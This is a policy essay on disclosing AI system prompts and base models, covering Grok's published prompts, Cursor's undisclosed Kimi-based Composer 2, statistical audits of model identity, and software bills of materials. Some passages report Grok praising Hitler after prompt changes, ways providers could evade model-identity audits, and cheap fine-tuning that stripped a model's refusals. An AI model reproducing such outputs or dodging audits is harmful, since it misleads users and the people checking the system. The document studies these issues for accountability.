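A short entry cannot convey what a system prompt does. Few people would guess that an instruction to keep replies brief would make a model worse at coding, or that an instruction to match a post's tone would lead it to praise Hitler. Anthropic and xAI each had to run experiments to discover these effects. Outsiders would need the full text of the prompt to run similar experiments, but publishing it may also help people who want to get around the prompt's instructions.

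### What publishing system prompts has achieved

xAI had already promised to publish the full text. In May 2025, after an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, the company began posting its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report by The Verge, described xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies to have made their prompts public.

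Publishing Grok's instructions let outsiders see changes quickly. By July 8, Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, had told Fortune (2025) that Grok had new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

The published prompts also let The New York Times test how xAI's instructions affected Grok's answers. The newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, using prompts that xAI had published at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 11, prompt changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which suggests that a prompt can only partly override a model's training. A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more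 neutral answers. Comparing Grok's old posts with its new ones would have been less informative, because xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, as PolitiFact notes.

For the antisemitic posts, however, the published prompts suggested the wrong cause, or at least an incomplete list of causes. Press reports connected the posts with the "politically incorrect" line, which anyone could read. xAI blamed the retired lines instead, and it evidently did not think the "politically incorrect" line was responsible, since it restored that permission on July 15. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the "tell it like it is" line appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use. A few days later Willison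 (2025) was able to link to the exact change that fixed a different fault in Grok 4, so the published history did work for changes that xAI made on purpose.

Product makers that want to keep their prompts private could instead publish a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the prompt's text. Changing even one character produces a different code. Pencilcase's server would calculate it from the instructions it actually sends, leaving out anything specific to one student, and would record each new code with the time. After an incident, the company could give its prompt to an investigator, who would recalculate the code and check that it matched. If a company publishes its prompts, anyone could make the comparison. Grok's fingerprint would have stopped matching the public text at about 11 pm on July 7, several hours before xAI's staff noticed the posts. The code would not have shown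 which lines were new, and a company could publish a false code unless an auditor had access to its server.

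## Cursor's undisclosed base model and how hidden models are identified

In March 2026 the company behind Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers, launched a model that, like the hypothetical Pencilcase Tutor, was derived from a base model its name doesn't reveal.

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Its maker, Anysphere, offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside its own cheaper model, Composer. Anysphere released Composer 2 on March 19. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model on a large new body of text, in this case mostly code. A careful reader could infer that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but the post did not name it, and the results table compared Composer 2 only with two earlier Composers.

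### A name in the network traffic

A developer who posts on X as Fynn found the base model's name within hours. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet. One outgoing request contained the identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" is probably March 17, two days before the launch.

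Georgiou and colleagues had tried the same kind of interception on Android apps, but they could usually trace requests only as far as the app maker's own server. Fynn was lucky with the timing, because Cursor had blocked interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. "At least rename the model ID," Fynn wrote. A company that wanted to hide its base model could choose any identifier it liked.

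Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the finding the same day. Robinson said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery and reports the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a different claim. The compute version is more likely to be correct, because VentureBeat also reports it and Cursor later gave a compute figure for Composer 2.5. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the next model's base.

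Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which its research team published that month. According to the report, the team chose Kimi after testing candidate models on predicting Cursor's own code, coding knowledge and tracking a program's state. By April 6, the launch post linked to the report but still did not mention Kimi.

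Cursor kept Sanger's promise in May. Its *Composer 2.5 is now live!* lists "Built on Kimi K2.5" among its five main points, after the price and a launch offer. Its product page, *Composer*, says that 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training. If Cursor counted the base the same way for both models, the additional training used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2, and between five and six times as much for Composer 2.5.

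Naming the base model doesn't seem to have hurt Composer 2.5's reputation with reviewers. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* described it as based on Kimi and reported that it came third on an independent index of coding agents. Politics may have hurt Cursor more. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that by November Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

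### The attribution clause in Kimi's licence

Kimi K2.5's licence may already have required Cursor to name the model. Moonshot released K2.5 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the software, but added one clause. It requires commercial products that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on their user interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A customer quoted the clause in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked why Cursor had not complied. The licence for the earlier Kimi K2 differs only in the name to be displayed.

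Cursor had nowhere near 100 million users, but it probably passed the threshold of $20 million in monthly revenue, and passing either threshold is enough. The Decoder reports more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers. Paid plans start at $20 a month, so a million subscriptions on the cheapest plan would bring in exactly $20 million a month. Some daily users pay nothing, while many business customers presumably pay more.

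It is less clear whether the clause bound Cursor. Cursor got the model through Fireworks, and a commercial agreement can replace the terms of a public licence. Moonshot called the partnership authorised in its statement but did not mention attribution. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor "may not" have met the requirement at first.

The clause is in effect a privately written duty to tell the public which model a product uses. It covers derived models however much further training they have had, a point that a law would also have to settle. But a customer who wants to know what is in a product can't enforce the clause, and Moonshot, which can, was pleased with the publicity. Small makers, such as the maker of Pencilcase, are exempt. Cursor's forum post announcing Composer 2.5 would not satisfy the clause by itself, because the clause requires disclosure in the product's user interface.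 Moonshot can also change the terms for later models, and Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that it did so for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### How much of the base model is left?

The best argument against declaring a derived model under its base model's name is that the name may mislead. In a post, Fynn called Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor's technical report compares the two models on three coding tests.

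| Test | Kimi K2.5, as Cursor measured it | Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported it | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | No figure | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The measured effect of Cursor's extra training depends a good deal on the benchmark. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored lower than even the original Composer, so a customer who heard only that Composer 2 "is" Kimi K2.5 would have expected a much worse tool. But the gap between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 is widest on this test, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, and Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same environment that customers use. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than one point above the figure Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

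None of these tests measures what supporters of disclosure worry about most. A derived model can inherit a flaw that its maker never looked for. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a joint report by two US House committees cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That finding does not establish that Kimi K2.5 has the flaw, or that the flaw would survive Cursor's training. If Cursor's model did have it, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks would probably miss it, and a customer who did not know the base model would have no reason to test for it.

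The share of compute a maker adds is a poor guide to what a user will notice, which is a good reason not to let makers drop the base model's name once their own training passes, say, half the total compute. The same House report estimates that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a new model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. That sum is tiny next to the cost of training the model, yet it was enough to remove nearly all of one important behaviour. Conversely, a maker could use three times the base model's compute on coding and leave its answers about Chinese politics much as they were.

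The Zhipu example also illustrates a risk in relying on a declaration. A school that saw "derived from model X" and looked up X's published refusal rate might be relying on safeguards that the product maker had trained away. A buyer can use the base model's name to decide which questions to ask, but still needs test results for the derived model.

### Country of origin

American politicians have taken up the Composer case mainly because Kimi is Chinese. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their model choices and their communications with Chinese suppliers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). In the foreword to the November report, the committees' chairmen argue that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing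 its origin. The committees compare this to the spread of network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026).

The committees' other examples involve less secrecy than Cursor's but show what a declaration would have to cover. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family, for customer support. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. One of them was embedded in a larger system and could take up to six months to replace, but DoorDash could switch models for most other uses almost at once.

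DoorDash was able to compile a list of 25 model families when Congress asked for one. The list would mean little to customers, but a regulator or a business partner could use it. A general rule could also borrow the list's $5,000 cut-off, which sensibly leaves out models that an engineer tried only briefly.

Knowing only a model's country of origin is less useful to a buyer than the committees suggest. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. A "Chinese model" label could lead customers to think their messages go to China when they do not. Some buyers have good reasons to care about origin, such as a government contract that restricts foreign components, and they need the model's name to check.

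In November 2026, officials at the US Treasury and the White House discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage their use without a new restriction, and it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. A disclosure rule meant to embarrass companies gives them a reason to hide what they use, and outsiders can't easily catch a false declaration. Fynn identified Cursor's undisclosed base model only because of an oversight by Cursor.

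### Naming both models

A declaration could name both models, as in "Composer 2, derived from Kimi K2.5". This credits the product maker's work and shows customers where to look for inherited problems. Cursor would have needed only one more line in its launch post, but that line would have admitted that it had not built the model from scratch. VentureBeat and The Decoder both suspect that this admission was the real drawback for a company valued at nearly $30 billion.

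The duty would end when a maker stopped using the other company's weights. Cursor says it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, and it would have no base to declare for that model. When a base model was itself built on another model, it is enough for the maker to name the nearest base, provided that its supplier has named its own. Software bills of materials, which list a product's components, can record these links.

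Naming the base model also helps when a product's version changes often. According to Cursor's product page, the company keeps training Composer on users' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. A record of the exact version would be out of date within hours, but the base model would be the same all month.

Distillation is a harder case because a company can train its model on another model's answers without copying any weights. The committees accuse leading Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The resulting model may reproduce some of the other model's behavior, but a declaration that lists base models would not reveal the distillation. Requiring companies to list every source of training data would turn a one-line entry into a very large document.

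### Asking the model and studying its habits

Without a leaked identifier, an outsider has to rely on the product's answers. Asking the chatbot which model it is gives only weak evidence, because the system prompt may instruct the model to use a product name such as Pencilcase Tutor, and a model trained on a competitor's answers may give the competitor's name.

Testers can also look for characteristic answers, because models differ in the phrases they use most, the subjects they refuse and the events their training data covers. Someone who uses several models every day may recognise one quickly, but a system prompt that asks for a different tone may mislead them. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), audits that rely only on output behaviour or style are often not robust to realistic model substitutions by a provider. The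 paper also notes that outsiders usually see a fixed interface and control neither the prompt nor the sampling settings. It proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services display. This would not have helped PIRG with the talking bear, which displays no summaries.

### A worked comparison

Testers can use a model's typical answers as the basis for a statistical test. Suppose Pencilcase declares that it uses a particular open-weight model. A tester downloads that model as a reference and asks it to "name an animal" 100 times, each time in a new conversation. It answers "elephant" 60 times. The tester then asks Pencilcase the same thing 100 times and gets "elephant" 30 times.

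If both systems really had the same habit, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 90 out of 200, or 0.45. The standard error of the difference between two samples of 100 would then be

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.070.

The observed difference is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Dividing this by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 4.3. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about once in 50,000 comparisons, so the tester can be confident that Pencilcase and the reference behave differently.

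The tester can't yet conclude that Pencilcase uses a different model, because Pencilcase's system prompt includes an instruction to give hints before answers. If the model gives a hint half the time ("It's grey and has a trunk") and otherwise names animals in the same proportions as the reference model, the count of elephants falls from 60 to 30 even though the model is the same.

In this case the tester could set the hints aside and find 30 elephants among the remaining 50 answers, again 60 per cent. Other prompts leave no such trace. An instruction to use examples that teenagers find interesting might make the model prefer sharks, and the tester couldn't tell from the replies whether the instruction or a different model was responsible. The tester would have to run the reference with Pencilcase's own system prompt and settings. An outsider who has only the model's name therefore can't reliably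 check it without the safety configuration.

A partial substitution is also much harder to detect. If Pencilcase had replaced its model entirely with one that says "elephant" 30 per cent of the time instead of 60, the tester would need only about 42 tries on each side for a four-in-five chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If Pencilcase sent just one message in ten to the other model, the rate would fall only to 57 per cent, and the tester would need about 4,200 tries on each side. Using many different questions would help, but a product may limit how many messages a user can send.

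### Audits from 2024 to 2026

Researchers have developed better versions of this test, mostly to check companies that host other companies' models. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared whole replies, instead of single words, from a service and a reference model. If the replies within each set resemble one another more than they resemble those in the other set, the two sets probably come from different distributions. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of the changes that the researchers had made on purpose. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Such a difference doesn't prove that a host swapped the model, because the host may, for example, have compressed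 it to save money, which also changes its answers.

A dishonest host might try to evade a test, unlike an honest one that only compresses the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to do this. A provider could mix replies from the right model with replies from a cheaper one, recognise common test questions and send only those to the right model, or reveal less information about each reply. These methods favour the provider because it only has to fool the people who check.

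*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the opposite risk, that an audit will accuse an honest provider. Its auditor sees only the returned text but has the declared model's weights, and so can run each reply through that model and calculate how likely the model was to write each successive piece. A reply that the declared model would almost never have written is suspicious. But honest providers also choose their own sampling settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. The paper therefore argues that an audit must allow for a range of honest set-ups, because comparing a service with a single reference confuses ordinary choices with fraud. Pencilcase's elephants are a small example of this mistake.

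*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows the size of the problem more clearly by testing an audit on known changes. In every row below, all the replies came from the changed set-up. The temperature setting controls how randomly the sampling code picks words.

| What had changed | Audits that raised an alarm | Estimated share of replies from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% | 4% |
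| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% | 11% |
| Same model, temperature of zero | 60% | 30% |
| Same model, minimal against high reasoning effort | 61% | 14% |
| Different base model | 78% | 53% |

The paper concludes that its audit flags real substitutions but not honest adjustments. This is fair for small changes in temperature but too generous for changes in reasoning effort, which raised alarms nearly as often as a different model did. The estimated substitution shares distinguish these two cases better than the alarms do, though the estimate for a complete substitution was only about half the true figure.

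Suppose a regulator used this audit on 100 products, ten of which ran a different model from the one declared. Of the 90 correctly declared products, 20 ran at a very different reasoning effort from the regulator's reference and 70 at a slightly different temperature. The regulator should expect about 26 alarms: eight from the falsely declared products, 12 from those with a different reasoning effort and six from those with a different temperature. Fewer than a third of the alarms would point to a false declaration, and the audit would miss two of the ten falsely declared products. An audit like this is good enough for deciding whose records to inspect, but not for fining anyone.

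Derived models are also hard to trace. A test of whether two models behave alike should correctly find that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 behave differently, but this would not show where Composer 2 came from.

### Hashes, confirmations and attestation

Better evidence requires someone inside the supply chain to cooperate.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who must cooperate | How a false declaration could survive |
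|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | That a stored model file is identical to a published one | The company that holds the file | The product runs a different file |
| Supplier confirmation | That a customer requested a named model | The supplier and any reseller | The product sends other requests elsewhere |
| Hardware attestation | That a particular server loaded particular weights and software | The company that runs the server | The product uses a second server |

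A file hash can serve as a fingerprint for the model file, like the one proposed for system prompts. An inspector can compare it with the hash of the supplier's public release. This takes little work, and a match is nearly impossible to fake for an unaltered open-weight model. Any further training changes the hash, so Composer 2's would not have matched Kimi K2.5's. A product maker that rents a model through an API has no file for the inspector to check.

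Asking the supplier to confirm which model a product uses works well for rented models, though a reseller can hide a customer's requests from the supplier, as may have happened with Alilo. For open-weight models, the supplier often has no records of use. Moonshot could confirm Cursor's use because the model came through a commercial partner. If Anysphere had downloaded the weights and run them on its own machines, Moonshot might have learned about it from Fynn.

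Hardware attestation uses chips with a protected mode. When the server starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and weights and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the hash against the declared model's. If the protected software also signs every reply, the auditor can tie each reply to a model. Of the three methods, only this one shows what was running rather than what a company stored or requested. It needs suitable chips and a company willing to set them up, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. For Pencilcase, the auditor would also need to see the signed reply before the output filter changed it, because changing a single word would invalidate the signature.

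None of these methods by itself identifies a derived model's base, but an inspector could do so by comparing the two models' weights directly. Further training starts from the base model's weights and usually leaves many of them close to their original values, whereas separately trained models would not resemble each other in this way. Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 both have 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and that exact match is already a strong clue. Checking the training records held by Cursor or Fireworks would be simpler still. An inspector with a legal right to see them could have identified the base model in minutes, while the public learned of it only because Cursor forgot to block a proxy.

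## Software bills of materials and their extension to AI

The public learned about Cursor's base model from an identifier in its network traffic. Ordinary software has a more orderly method of disclosure, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of components. The list is nested because a component can have components of its own. A flaw disclosed in December 2021 shows why an organisation might want one.

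### Log4j

Log4j is a free tool, maintained by volunteers, that records what a program is doing. Developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look things up on other servers while it wrote its records. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found that an attacker who got a program to record a specially written message could use this feature to make Log4j fetch code from another server and run it.

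The flaw became public on December 9, 2021. The Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j, released a fix the next day, and US government analysts gave it the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Organisations then had to find their copies of Log4j before attackers did. Apache could not help them look, because it had no list of who used its software.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had the staff to act on it. The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government had set up to study major security failures. Israel's cyber agency told it that a detailed database of systems, combined with scanning, had helped the agency respond. Many other organisations had to wait for sellers to tell them whether a product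 contained Log4j, because it often sat several layers down, where common scanning tools could miss it. From December 13 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of affected products, which it compiled with outside researchers and vendors while the attacks were already under way.

One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, including both the search and the repairs. That is roughly a year's work for 16 people. The Board learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though it warned that few organisations collect or report such information. Much of the known harm was therefore the staff time spent and the other work staff had to put off.

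With an SBOM for each product, an organisation could have searched for "Log4j" and found the copy in the third layer of its payroll system. It would also have needed the version number to tell whether a product was safe, because researchers reported four more flaws by December 28, and the releases that fixed them ran from 2.16.0 to 2.17.1.

The Board itself qualified this claim with the word "theoretically". It spoke with groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of software that could read the lists automatically. The Log4j case is good evidence that organisations need to know what is in their software, but not that SBOMs, as they existed in 2021, met that need.

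### Who receives the list

In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that told the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM). The plan was for companies selling software to the government to give purchasers an SBOM directly or post it on a public website. The department's telecommunications agency published the minimum elements on July 12, five months before the Log4j flaw became public.

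Federal purchasing rules became looser in 2026. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to obtain a form from the producers of certain software, attesting to their own secure development practices, before using it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The Trump administration first dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), and then withdrew the requirement in January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own policy. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, and their contracts may include a right to request a current SBOM. For a cloud platform, that SBOM should describe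 the running system. A company that sells an AI product to two federal agencies could therefore have to provide an SBOM to only one of them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include an SBOM in the product's technical documentation. These products include most connected devices and the software sold for them. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components. Market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, can ask to see it, but the manufacturer does not have to publish it or give it to customers. As adopted, the Act's main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

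| Policy | Who can obtain the SBOM | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2021 | Purchasers, directly or from a public website | Only through later federal purchasing rules |
| US purchasing memo, January 2026 | A federal agency, on request | If the agency puts it in the contract |
| CISA's minimum elements, July 2026 | Those who need it, subject to access controls | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Market surveillance authorities | Yes |

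A talking bear or a homework app sold in Europe would probably fall under the Act, but the model behind it might not. The Act counts processing on a remote server as part of the product only if the manufacturer designed the software or took responsibility for its development. Pencilcase's own server software meets that test, but a general-purpose model that a supplier built for thousands of customers probably does not. Pencilcase could therefore have an SBOM that is complete under European law but leaves out the model, the component a parent would most want to know about.

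PIRG's researchers could not have demanded an SBOM for Kumma under any of these policies. SBOMs are mainly for business customers and regulators. These groups have software that can search thousands of entries, and they can use contracts or legal powers to follow up on what they find.

### Versions, depth and missing entries

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced the 2021 minimum elements with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. The new fields include a digital signature and the component's licence and hash. The document creates no legal duties, but buyers can copy it into contracts. Three of its rules would matter greatly for AI products.

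Each version or update of a product should have its own SBOM. This is easy for a desktop program released twice a year, but Cursor releases improved versions of Composer several times a day. CISA concedes that sending a new list for every change to a cloud service may overwhelm both the sender and the recipient, and suggests that customers could fetch a snapshot through an API as needed. Issuing a new SBOM also requires knowing that a new version exists. CISA expects the company that releases a component to issue its new SBOM, so when a supplier points an alias to another model, the supplier would have to issue one first.

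CISA asks for every component to be listed, including the components of components. Its phrase "no minimum depth" could be misread as permission to stop at the first layer. The 2021 version asked only for the top level, which was as much as the tools of the time could manage. Applied to AI, the new rule would require a maker that lists "Pencilcase Tutor" to list the base model underneath it, and then the model that base was built on.

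Finally, an author who leaves a field empty has to say whether the information is unknown or withheld. The 2021 rules treated both as "known unknowns", and organisations complained that they could not tell which applied. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 left out the base model. Under the new rule, Cursor could still have withheld the name, but it would have had to write "withheld" in that field, and customers would have known what to ask. CISA adds that a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

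### How good are SBOMs in practice?

CISA dropped a 2021 rule that asked recipients of a software bill of materials (SBOM) to tolerate mistakes, on the ground that they "can expect SBOM data to be accurate" now that the tools have improved. It gives no error rate to support this. It also treats checking an SBOM's accuracy and completeness as outside the scope of its document, though it suggests that recipients scan the software for components the SBOM omits. The digital signature proves who wrote an SBOM and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are correct.

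*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) cites one company's count of 88 standards and regulations that concerned SBOMs by June 2026. More than 24 commercial and open-source tools were signed up for a CISA showcase in 2024. These figures show that governments ask for SBOMs and that companies can produce them, but not whether SBOMs have helped anyone find a vulnerability like the one in Log4j faster. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, yet the memo concedes that such lists do not by themselves make customers much safer. It also notes that even a basic task like naming components consistently has taken several technical papers to discuss.

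According to Friedman and Leiserson, one practical strength of an SBOM is that a buyer can easily check whether it exists and has the right format. If the buyer then finds an unlisted component, the seller may be in breach of contract on the face of it, and the buyer doesn't have to prove that the component did any harm. A contract between a school district and Pencilcase could work the same way.

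### The G7's list for AI

On May 12, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a version of the SBOM for AI systems. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI, the French agency, presents it as guidance on what people can reasonably expect such a list to contain, and expects it to change as the technology does. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act.

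The G7 list supplements an ordinary SBOM. Its 50 fields fall into seven clusters, which describe the list itself (10 fields), the system as a whole (9), and the system's models (13), datasets (10), infrastructure (2), security (4) and performance indicators (2).

Six of the 13 model fields identify the model and the terms for using it: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer and licence. The hash value and hash algorithm let someone with the model file check that it is the right one. The remaining five are a description, the model's properties (such as its size), its input and output properties, its training properties, and links to outside documents.

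The base model goes in the description, which should cover the model's "lineage". The G7's examples of lineage include models used for distillation as well as models that a maker trained further. A list that followed these examples would reveal distillation, which a declaration of base models alone would miss. The producer field can hold several names, so Composer 2's entry could name both Moonshot and Anysphere. The system fields include a description of the data flow, with the outside APIs that the product calls. If Alilo had filled that in truthfully, OpenAI would have known how the bunny's traffic might be reaching it.

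The list is much weaker on safety configuration. Its "security controls" field gives input and output filters as an example, alongside encryption, access controls and defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), but there is no field for the system prompt or age settings. These are missing because the list is meant to protect AI systems from attackers. The Kumma bear gave dangerous answers without being attacked, and the list has no obvious place for the settings that were supposed to prevent them.

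Friedman and Leiserson also argue that the G7's "minimum elements" are not really a minimum, since the agencies say none is mandatory. They call the security-controls field open-ended and doubt that different companies would fill it in consistently. They criticize the G7 for drawing up its list without wide consultation, whereas software companies, open-source developers and security researchers helped write the original SBOM rules.

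The paper's starting list for models is shorter. It has separate entries for a model's origin (the organisation that created it) and its supplier (the organisation the product maker got it from). For Composer 2 these would be Moonshot and Fireworks AI. The list leaves out guardrails until people agree on how to describe them. The paper is right that a vague field produces entries no one can compare, but for a product like Pencilcase, waiting for a perfect vocabulary would leave out most of what the maker controls, and an entry such as "output filter: off" is already clear enough.

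### A declaration for Pencilcase

Suppose Pencilcase's maker rents a model called Heron 4 directly from a hypothetical supplier, Heron, and runs the input filter on its own server, using a downloaded copy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard. The maker could fill in a short declaration based on the G7's fields, with two lines added at the end.

| Field | Entry | What the maker knows |
|---|---|---|
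| Model name and identifier | Heron 4, "heron-4-2026-09-10" | Known: this is the name it requests |
| Model version | Release of September 10, 2026 | Taken on trust: Heron promises that the name is fixed |
| Model producer | Heron | Taken on trust |
| Model hash value | Unknown | Unknown: it never receives the file |
| Lineage | Unknown | Unknown: Heron has not said |
| Model licence | Heron's commercial terms | Known |
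| Second model | gpt-oss-safeguard, with its hash | Known: it has the file |
| System data flow | Phone to Pencilcase's server to Heron's API and back, with no reseller | Known |
| Security controls | Input and output filters on for all messages; thresholds withheld | Known, partly withheld |
| System prompt (added) | Text withheld; last changed November 3, 2026 | Known, partly withheld |
| Age setting (added) | 11 to 16, on every account | Known |

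The maker could write most of this in an afternoon by copying it from its own settings. The G7's ten dataset fields would also be quick, but only because Pencilcase did not train Heron 4, its main model, and would have to enter "unknown" in nearly all of them for that model. Friedman and Leiserson expect this to be common, because the largest suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret. The two writers would still keep the fields and record each gap openly, hoping that customers will start to press suppliers for answers.

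CISA and the G7 tell an author who has no access to a model's file to enter "unknown" for its hash. This is honest, but Pencilcase's list then has a hash for the small filter model and not for the model that writes the replies.

The word "unknown" in the lineage line also hides the fact that Heron certainly knows whether it built Heron 4 on another company's model. The rule is about what the SBOM's author knows, and the author here is Pencilcase, so Pencilcase writes "unknown" even though Heron is withholding the answer. CISA lets authors link to a separate SBOM for each component. If Heron published one, it would have to write "none", name the base model or admit that it was withholding the name.

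Pencilcase has a better reason to withhold its filter thresholds. A student who knew them could reword a question until it scored just below the limit. CISA asks authors to have a process for questions about security-related information they have left out, so a school district could ask to see the thresholds in confidence.

### Searching forty products for one model

Suppose a school district uses 40 AI products and has a declaration for each. Researchers then discover that the September release of Heron 4 sometimes writes a fasting plan for a student who presents the request as biology homework.

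| What the declaration lists | Products | What the district asks |
|---|---|---|
| The September release of Heron 4 | 6 | How often does your product do this? |
| Heron 4 through an alias, with no date | 3 | Which release are you using? |
| A model derived from Heron 4 | 2 | Did the behaviour survive your training? |
| Model unknown or withheld | 5 | Is it Heron 4? |
| Only other models | 24 | Nothing yet |

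The district has to contact 16 makers instead of 40, and it can start with the six that certainly use the release. Without declarations, it would be waiting to hear from the makers, like the organisations that waited for their vendors to tell them about Log4j.

The five makers that did not name a model could refuse to answer. To prevent this, Friedman and Leiserson suggest a duty that governments and customers could impose before anyone agrees on a standard list. A company would have to keep an inventory of its components, including its models, and be able to work out quickly whether a new risk affected it. Customers could then ask specific questions without seeing the whole inventory. Similarly, Congress has already required government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware from three named Chinese companies. Customers would have to trust the answers, but Friedman and Leiserson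 point to contract law and penalties for false claims as a deterrent. They regard an internal inventory as a step towards a list that customers can see.

The 24 products that list other models are less safe than they look. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect a product if the product's SBOM doesn't list the flawed component. This reasoning works for Log4j if the list is complete, because a product without Log4j cannot have Log4j's flaw. But another supplier may have trained its model on similar data in a similar way, so that model may also write fasting plans. The district would be wise to try the same question on a few of the 24.

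### How would the district hear of the flaw?

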